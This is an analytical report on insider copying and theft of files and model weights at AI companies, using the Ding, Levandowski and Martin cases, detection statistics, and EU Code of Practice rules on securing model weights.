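| 5 | 7% | 59% |
| 50 | 42% | 94% |

Multiplying the odds this way also requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent. If the alarm reacts to large batches of PDFs, it will mostly flag people who convert their notes before saving them, and investigators may then count that conversion as disguise. If 20% of the flagged innocent people show this sign of disguise, rather than 4%, the thieves' share in the main example falls from 59% to 23%.

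### Linwei Ding's notes

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of AI chips into supercomputers. From his first day he kept extensive notes on his work laptop, including a summary of a self-help book. He also pasted in text and screenshots from confidential internal documents. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023 he converted notes to PDFs and uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

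Those facts fit a diligent engineer backing up his notes, but the uploads began in May 2022, the month he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup looking for a chief technology officer. Rongshu offered him the job in June and he accepted. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors he could build a computing platform like Google's.

Google had a chance to work this out in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to his personal Drive. Some contained information about employees, which suggested that he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On December 8, an investigator questioned Ding, who was in China, by video. He said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case without knowing about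 the 14,000 pages. Google learned of Ding's company three weeks later from an outside tip about a presentation he had given in Beijing.

NCSC's advice to begin by asking staff what problem they are trying to solve works well with people who answer honestly. Google also had records it could have checked the answer against. Ding's laptop had a network address in China while his badge was being used to open doors in California. Google's upload and download tracking alone logs six million events a day, so nobody was likely to notice the mismatch by chance, but an investigator looking at Ding could have found it. The uploads were harder to spot because, as a Google security employee testified, copying and pasting had removed the authors' names and source folders that the company's software relied on.

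Theft of trade secrets is a US federal crime only if the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. An employee who copies a file to do the owner's work lacks that intent, even if the copying breaks company rules.

Prosecutors therefore had to show why Ding had uploaded the files, and they relied on the order of events. They argued that he uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). They also pointed to his lies. He had named a Google vice president as a reference for a startup program, with an email address that prosecutors said he had set up himself. He downloaded a voice changer the day before the program was due to phone this reference. When Google cut off his access, he deleted the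 voice changer and thousands of PDFs from his laptop.

His lawyers said the files were personal notes that helped him remember his work, and one of them told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone or opened them after the upload. More than 160,000 Google employees could read many of them, and one item marked "Confidential" was a cartoon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

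The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). In August he threw out the espionage convictions, which required proof that Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would. Chhabria found that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the last months of 2023 (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)), but the uploads had ended that April.

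Chhabria's reasoning matters for convenience copying because it ties intent to the time of copying. An employee who takes files home in March to finish a project, and decides in September to use them for a rival, did not steal them in March. The September decision may be a separate offense, but investigators who treat it as evidence of intent at the time of the upload would be making the inference that Chhabria rejected.

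Ding asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had lost nothing (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). The judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

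### Anthony Levandowski and Harold Martin

Anthony Levandowski, a founder of Google's self-driving car project, resigned in January 2016 and within months had created a company that Uber bought. According to the Justice Department, he downloaded thousands of project files to his personal laptop as he prepared to leave. When prosecutors charged him with 33 counts in 2019, his lawyers replied that he had been entitled to use the files when he downloaded them and that none had gone to Uber.

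He pleaded guilty to one count the next year, admitting that he had downloaded a document of weekly updates on the project to benefit himself and Uber. He also admitted opening it after he had resigned, the Justice Department said. A guilty plea is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone facing up to ten years on each of 33 counts has good reason to accept the government's version. But it is hard to find an innocent explanation for opening the file when he no longer had any Google work to finish.

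Prosecutors called Levandowski's conduct "brazen and shocking," and he asked for mercy (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*). President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his 18-month sentence.

Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took classified documents home for two decades and filled his house, car and garden shed with them. Investigators first feared that he had supplied a foreign power or the Shadow Brokers, a group that published NSA hacking tools, but they seem to have concluded that his collecting was a symptom of mental disturbance (Pulse Uganda). One of his lawyers said in 2016 that Martin began taking material home to be better prepared for his job, and that this became a compulsion. At his sentencing in 2019, the defense described him as a compulsive hoarder with undiagnosed autism who had never betrayed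 his country. Robert Hur, then the US attorney for Maryland, replied, "This isn't just hoarding" (NTD).

According to DW, the judge acknowledged there was no evidence Martin had meant to pass anything on, and sentenced him to nine years. The court never had to choose between the two accounts of why he took the material, because willfully keeping defense information is a crime whatever the motive. Martin's sentence was about nine times as long as Ding's, although Ding meant to profit, so prison terms are a poor guide to whether someone was stealing.

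If his lawyer's account is right, Martin moved from convenience copying to hoarding without making any single decision that an investigator could have caught. NCSC lists hoarding among the reasons that malicious insiders take data, but adds that many staff save useful emails and documents without malice.

### What investigators look for

Each common sign of theft has an innocent explanation, and a careful thief can avoid most of them.

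| Sign | Innocent explanation | How a thief avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying shortly before resigning | Saving personal files before returning a laptop | Copies months earlier |
| Files unrelated to the person's job | Curiosity, or a recent change of team | Takes only their own project's files |
| Disguise or lies | Fear of a reprimand | Uses the same route as everyone else |
| Deletion | Tidying up, perhaps on request | Leaves the files where they are |
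| Use after leaving | Looking up an old file out of habit | Uses the files where nobody can see |

Timing is the most popular of these. Netskope cites a 2020 report by the security company Securonix in which 60% of insider-threat cases involved someone preparing to leave. Like CMU SEI's research on departing thieves, the report covers only known cases. NCSC suggests closer monitoring for the 30 days before a departure and when staff hear that they may lose their jobs. Ding resigned on December 26, 2023, eight months after the last of the uploads at issue, so even a 91-day review would have missed them. His uploads did coincide with his job talks, which was the incriminating timing, but the talks took place on WeChat, where Google couldn't see them.

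Job relevance did little to distinguish theft from convenience copying in the two Google cases, because both men took files from their own field. It was more useful after Ding resigned, when he tried to open a series of internal documents, including some he had no permission to read.

Ordinary note-taking can look like disguise, since NCSC's list of obfuscation methods includes pasting text into a new document, taking screenshots and saving in another format. Lies are better evidence of theft, though they may show only that the person knows the rule. David Petraeus, the former CIA director, used fake webmail accounts to communicate with his biographer, which NCSC takes as a sign that he knew he was acting improperly. Ding's lies were stronger evidence because they concerned a second job, and an ordinary note-taker would have had nothing to hide about that.

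Deletion is weakest as evidence when an employer has asked for it, as Google asked Ding to do on December 8. His later deletions, minutes after he found he was locked out, look much worse.

Using copied data after leaving is the strongest sign of theft, but it usually comes too late to prevent the loss. Written plans can be almost as direct and may turn up earlier. The hospitality app Dorsia alleges that a former engineer planned his move to a rival on a Claude account that Dorsia paid for, and ignored the chatbot's warning that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information (Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*). No court has tested that claim.

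Nearly all this evidence comes from people who were caught, so it gives some idea of how often thieves show a sign but almost no idea of how often innocent people do. By Bayes' rule, both rates are needed to estimate how likely it is that someone who shows the sign is a thief. A company could estimate the rate among innocent people with little effort by taking a random sample of uploads by staff who are under no suspicion and counting how many of those staff had converted the files first or were about to change jobs.

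### Data for testing detectors

Researchers who design detection software rarely get real logs, because employers don't want to publish their staff's behavior. Many use the CERT Insider Threat Test Dataset from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a synthetic dataset that simulates the logins, emails, web visits and USB use of an invented company. It includes scripted thefts. In one, an employee looks for work at competitors and then copies far more than usual to a USB drive. In another, an employee who survived a round of layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain.

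Results depend heavily on which version is used, because the number of planted insiders varies. Release 4.2 has 70 among 1,000 employees, and release 6.2 has five among 4,000. If software caught 90% of the insiders and wrongly flagged 2% of everyone else, about 77% of the people it flagged would be insiders in release 4.2, compared with about 5% in release 6.2. Release 6.2 is much closer to a real company, so high accuracy on release 4.2 is weak evidence of how well the software would work for a security team.

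Neither release labels well-meaning staff who take work home as a separate group. A detector can score well by separating thieves from staff who do nothing unusual, which is easier than separating thieves from staff who copy files to meet a deadline. The thieves are also planted, so their behavior reflects assumptions about how thieves act.

A Singapore university recorded 24 real people in a contest where teams acted as rival companies. Their behavior is more natural than simulated behavior, but 24 people are too few to reproduce a base rate of one in hundreds, and the participants weren't risking their careers.

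### Accusing the wrong person

In the main example, the alarm flags about 62 innocent people in a month. If they were different people each month, that would be more than 700 in a year, or 7% of the staff. A short, polite question does each of them little harm, but an accusation can get them fired and do damage that outlasts an acquittal.

The best-documented false accusations concern scientists with links to China. Prosecutors charged Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, with hiding his ties to a Chinese university from NASA. His case didn't involve copied files, but it also depended on intent, and in 2021 a judge acquitted him after finding no evidence that he meant to deceive the agency (Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*). By then Hu had spent more than a year under house arrest and lost his post, though the university later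 took him back. In Ding's case, Judge Chhabria said in 2025 that he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

Treating nationality as evidence of theft is unfair and nearly useless. Suppose a third of an AI company's innocent researchers come from China. Even if every thief did too, being from China would be only three times as common among thieves as among innocent researchers. Using it as evidence would raise the thieves' share of flagged people from 7% to 18%, while casting suspicion on a third of the research staff.

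Failing to catch a thief can also do serious harm. The FBI searched Ding's house on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Without the outside tip, he would probably have left with everything he had copied.

A sensible response therefore depends on how strong the evidence is and whether the company can undo the step it takes. At 7%, the company can save the logs, check the person's earlier uploads and only then ask about them. It can also suspend access to the most valuable files for a few days, which would annoy an innocent researcher but is unlikely to do lasting harm. At 59%, it still shouldn't dismiss anyone without finding out more. It should ask the person to delete files only as a last step, after recording what they had.

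Monitoring also burdens people who are never accused of anything. NCSC says it should be proportionate and lawful, and neither covert nor aimed at individuals. But the same guidance recommends focusing on "users of concern", which is hard to do without aiming at individuals. A company can reduce this conflict by publishing what triggers closer monitoring, such as resignation or access to model weights, and applying the same triggers to everyone, including executives.

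### Whether fewer innocent copies would help

If staff had less reason to use personal storage, the crowd around the thieves would shrink. With the same five thieves and the same alarm, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Innocent uploaders | Innocent people flagged | Thieves' share of people flagged | Share among those who also disguised files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,095 | 61.9 | 7% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 18% | 82% |
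| 300 | 6 | 43% | 94% |

Cutting innocent uploads by two thirds improves the first alarm's results about as much as making it three times more accurate would, without requiring better software.

The improvement could be smaller in practice. The first people to switch to an approved tool may be the cautious ones, who seldom set off alarms anyway. If the 1,000 who remain are careless enough for the alarm to flag 6% of them, the company still has 60 false alarms a month. Thieves may also notice that personal uploads now stand out and choose another route, so the alarm catches fewer than 90% of them.

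Other ways to take data out are slow for documents and sometimes useless for models. Photographing 14,000 pages at one every five seconds would take more than 19 hours, and photography doesn't work at all for a 140-gigabyte checkpoint. A thief who wants the weights has to move a large file. If staff had an approved way to test models from home, very few innocent people would do the same.

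## Limits on where model weights may be copied

A company can enforce a rule about where model weights may be kept without deciding whether a copy was theft. A researcher who wants to try a model over the weekend and an engineer who plans to sell it both need the file on a machine the company doesn't control, and the company can forbid that for everyone.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, includes a rule limiting where model weights may be copied. Independent experts wrote the Code to help AI developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures apply only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them.

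The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Appendix 4.2 deals with "unreleased model parameters", meaning weights that the public can't download. It lists six objectives and a way to achieve each. Four of them affect copying:

| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy | A secure internal registry of all devices and locations that hold the weights |
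| Prevent unauthorized copying to unmanaged devices | Access management on every device that stores weights, with alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
| Prevent unauthorized access in storage and in transit | Encryption, with the keys on a security chip |
| Prevent unauthorized access during temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't keep the data |

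The alert in the second row is an odd preventive measure because it goes off when copying is already under way. A company can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the replacement in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

The duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A checkpoint on a former researcher's desktop is neither public nor deleted, so the company should still be accounting for it years later. However, the security commitment has a large exception for any model that is less capable than some model anyone can download. As public models improve, the Code stops covering a company's older models, even if competitors would still like to have them.

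### Legal status in December 2026

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires developers of the most advanced models to protect them adequately against cyberattacks and theft. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

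A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show compliance another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), it can also expect more requests for information. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

The European Commission gave signatories a lenient first year and said it would enforce the rules with fines from August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order changes. Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

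The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, and asked developers of the most advanced models additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their security practices after recent incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to go beyond such requests, conduct evaluations and, if necessary, impose fines.

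The EU has few people for this work. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, put the new enforcement team at 38 people. A year earlier, the Code's lead drafters had backed a proposal for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit alone, though the two figures may not cover the same jobs.

### Fewer places and fewer people

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights advised developers to keep all copies in a small number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who can access them. An earlier example in which 300 people had access, and each had a 1% chance of taking a copy home in a given year, shows how much the second step could help. Another way to lower the risk is to require a colleague's approval for each copy. Suppose that colleagues refuse nine requests in ten from people who want a copy at home:

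| People with access | Colleague's approval | Chance of at least one home copy in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Not required | 95% |
| 30 | Not required | 26% |
| 300 | Required | 26% |
| 30 | Required | 3% |

The calculation assumes that nobody can bypass the approval step and that people decide independently. Under those assumptions, cutting access by 90% reduces the risk as much as having a strict approver, without taking up an approver's time.

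If a company keeps its model weights on a few central systems, an intruder who gets into one of them may find every model there. But the company can watch those systems more closely than it could watch hundreds of laptops.

Two large developers have described similar controls. In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that more than one person had to approve access to the storage for its research model weights, and that its research systems could connect only to internet addresses on an approved list. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people had to authorize access to weights. It also described "preliminary" limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, and said it could block unusual traffic. It expected the limits to eventually be low enough that taking the weights out unnoticed would be very hard. Neither company said how many people had access, and Anthropic didn't give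 the size of its limits. Both may have changed their controls since.

### One weekend copy and five controls

Suppose a researcher wants to put a 4-bit copy of an unreleased 70-billion-parameter model on her home desktop. The file is 35 GB.

If the company relies only on a registry, she is supposed to ask its administrator to add the desktop, and the administrator should refuse because the company can't manage that machine. If she doesn't ask, the registry won't list her copy. The company can make the registry more useful by having the storage system add an entry whenever someone reads out a whole model. An investigator could then ask on Monday about any entry with no matching new location.

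When an employee logs in to copy a weights file, the access management system checks that her role allows her to read it and that the destination is a managed device, then records the account, file, destination and time. If she copies the file straight to an unmanaged desktop, an alert goes off. Even a late alert is useful against convenience copying, because she will probably answer honestly and delete the file if a security analyst phones her that evening. No alert goes off if she saves the file to her managed work laptop and then moves it to a USB stick. The company then depends on the laptop's data-loss prevention software or a ban on USB storage.

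With encryption, she can carry the file home but can't open it there, because the key is on a chip inside the company's machine and the desktop can't get it. Encryption protects the file even if she used a route that nobody was monitoring. It fails if the program that made the 4-bit copy saved it unencrypted, and conversion tools often write ordinary files to disk. A company that follows the Code therefore has to adapt those tools as well as the main storage.

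Under a two-person rule, an employee who wants to copy model weights fills in a request with the file, destination, purpose and end date. A colleague checks that the destination is an approved device and that the purpose requires a copy, and the system records both names. The colleague would presumably refuse a copy made only for convenience. But the employee may already have approval to read the model for her daily work, and if that approval also lets her save a copy, she can do so without a second request. The rule works best when the system asks for approval each time someone moves weights somewhere new. It also fails when approvers stop reading the requests, as people do with warnings they see every day.

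Equipment at the edge of the network enforces limits on outgoing traffic without anyone making a request. It checks where the data is going and how much has already gone there. A list of approved addresses would stop an upload to her personal cloud account immediately. A limit on volume would let the upload begin, then slow it down or cut it off. Neither limit affects copying to a USB stick.

### How long a limit delays a copy

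The time it takes to move a file under a daily limit is:

days = file size ÷ daily limit

| File | Size | At 10 GB a day | At 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 168 MB | 24 minutes | 4 hours |
| 70 billion parameters, 4 bits | 35 GB | 3.5 days | 35 days |
| 70 billion parameters, 16 bits | 140 GB | 14 days | 140 days |
| Larger model | 1 TB | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| One trillion parameters, with optimizer state | 12 TB | 3.3 years | 33 years |

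Ten gigabytes a day is a little under one megabit per second, about a twentieth of the home upload speed used in earlier examples. If the researcher started her upload at six on Friday evening, she would have about 26 GB by nine on Monday morning. That is most of the quantized file, which is useless until complete. The limit therefore prevents convenience copying nearly as well as a block would, because the copy would arrive too late for her to use over the weekend.

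A patient thief would be less discouraged. The company has to notice the transfer before it ends, so the limit should depend on how long that usually takes:

daily limit = size of the smallest file worth protecting ÷ days needed to notice

If a company takes 30 days to notice the copying, its limit would have to be below about 1.2 GB a day to protect the 35 GB copy. Google took about 19 months to notice Linwei Ding's document uploads. A company that took that long would need a limit of about 60 MB a day, which a few presentations would use up. No practical limit would protect the adapter.

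The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to each researcher or to the whole cluster. If each of 500 researchers may send out 10 GB a day, together they can send 5 TB, and someone with access to four accounts could move the 35 GB file in one day. Under a single limit for the whole cluster, extra accounts don't let anyone send more, but everyone's logs, code and results have to fit within it.

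Servers that answer customers are harder to limit. A developer that generated a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would send out about 4 TB of text. An engineer who could slip weights into that stream would have room for more than a hundred copies of the 35 GB file. The Code's Appendix 4.3 recommends limiting the rate of output from interfaces that have access to weights, and limiting how many people can use interfaces without such protections.

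### Material that has no central copy

Transfer limits do not protect the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that builds on the 2024 one, covers how to protect techniques such as a better training method or a way to clean data. These techniques exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of the most valuable can be described in a few sentences. Researchers need to know them to do their jobs, so a company cannot lock them up as it can a checkpoint.

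RAND recommends compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the knowledge they need. If the people who clean the training data don't know how the model's architecture works, an engineer who emails his notes home exposes only one part of the method. RAND also advises reducing the number of devices that hold such material and securing the rest. It proposes five levels of protection and suggests that a company might reasonably choose the fourth for its weights and only the second for its methods.

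A thief can use stolen weights immediately. Using a stolen method takes computing power and skilled staff, but the method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them. In convenience copying, notes and code are probably a more common problem than weights, because they are small, staff use them all day, and a researcher may not think of her own notes as a company secret.

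### What the limits cost researchers

There is little public evidence on how much these limits hinder work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They concluded that their two lowest security levels impose little burden, while the two highest would probably change how an organization works, with isolated facilities and limits on travel and communication. They expect protecting methods to reduce productivity more than protecting weights, because it restricts more of people's daily work. These are predictions, and the study didn't measure lost research time.

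The staff time a rule takes up depends mostly on how many copies it covers. In the earlier example, 500 researchers each move ten weight files a week. If a second person spent three minutes approving each of the 5,000 moves, approvals would take 250 hours a week, or more than six full-time jobs. If the system automatically allowed the 99% of moves that are between approved machines, and a second person reviewed only the rest, approvals would take two and a half hours a week.

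Delays in copying weights do the most harm during debugging. Suppose a training run on 10,000 chips crashes at two in the morning, and the engineer on duty needs to load the last checkpoint on another company machine to find out why. If the chips cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for three hours until an approver wakes up wastes $60,000. A rule requiring approval for every copy would cause this delay, but a rule against copying weights to unmanaged devices would not, because the engineer is using a company machine.

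Each delay of this kind gives managers a reason to grant exceptions. A company that grants five a month with no end date has 60 extra places where weights may be kept after a year, but if each exception expires after two weeks, it has only two or three at any time. The Code requires a company to make someone responsible for monitoring risk, and this can be an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. That executive could also decide on exceptions.

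### What people need instead

Each rule gets in the way of some legitimate work, so it needs a substitute.

| Rule | Work it gets in the way of | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| No weights on unmanaged devices | Trying prompts at home | A remote workspace, where the model runs on a company server and the home computer shows only the screen |
| A second person approves each copy | Fixing a crashed run at night | An approver on call, or emergency access that alerts the security team and gets a review the next morning |
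| A daily limit on outgoing traffic | Sending weights to a hosting partner | A separate route to named partners |
| Copies that open only on company machines | A demonstration without a reliable connection | A company laptop with its own key and an expiry date |

The remote workspace matters most for convenience copying, because it gives the researcher what she wanted on Friday evening. It has to start quickly and have enough computing power free at weekends, or she will consider the USB stick again. It also has to fit with the transfer limit. A screen image at five megabits per second uses 2.25 GB an hour, so under a limit of 10 GB a day she would lose her connection after about four and a half hours. The company can count screen traffic separately or give her a text-only connection. Someone could in theory smuggle data out through the screen, but a well-meaning researcher has no reason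 to make that deliberate effort.

A remote workspace doesn't protect methods, since a person at home can still read the code on the screen. According to RAND's short account of the 2026 report, seeing a screen can be enough to reveal a method, and the highest levels of protection could restrict remote work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice of level to each company. A developer that chose one restricting remote work would lose the best substitute for taking weights home, and would need to give people good reasons and enough time to finish their work at the office.

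Approval also has to be fast enough that staff keep asking for it. A company could track how long requests wait and treat longer waits as a warning that staff may stop asking.

### What outsiders can check

The Code's signatories are public, but each describes its security measures in a report that it gives the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market, and the public gets at most a summary. The report must include any available findings from independent security reviewers. The open letter that Uuk describes objects that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and argues that the EU should be able to verify them.

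Some of the claims in this area are much easier to verify than others:

| Claim | How an outsider with access could test it |
|---|---|
| "We keep a registry of all copies" | Pick machines at random and see whether the weights on them are in the registry |
| "Two people approve access" | Pick entries from the access log and ask for both names |
| "Copying to an unmanaged device raises an alert" | Try it with a harmless file in the same format |
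| "Our traffic limit is 10 GB a day" | Send 11 GB of random data and see what happens |
| "No weights are on employees' home computers" | No practical test |

A few tests are weak evidence that an alert is reliable. If a reviewer makes 20 trial copies and the alert goes off every time, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 14% of such copies. To get that figure below 1%, the reviewer needs about 300 trials without a miss. The trials also cover only routes the reviewer thought of. The Code calls for regular independent reviews and frequent simulated attacks "as appropriate", which leaves companies some freedom over how much testing they do.

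Signatories must also tell the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which under the Code includes the exfiltration of weights. It is unclear whether a copy that a researcher made to work on over the weekend would count if nobody stole it, and a company that found such a copy would have an obvious reason to decide that it didn't.

The AI Office has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A colleague's report may be the only evidence a regulator gets of a copy on a home computer.
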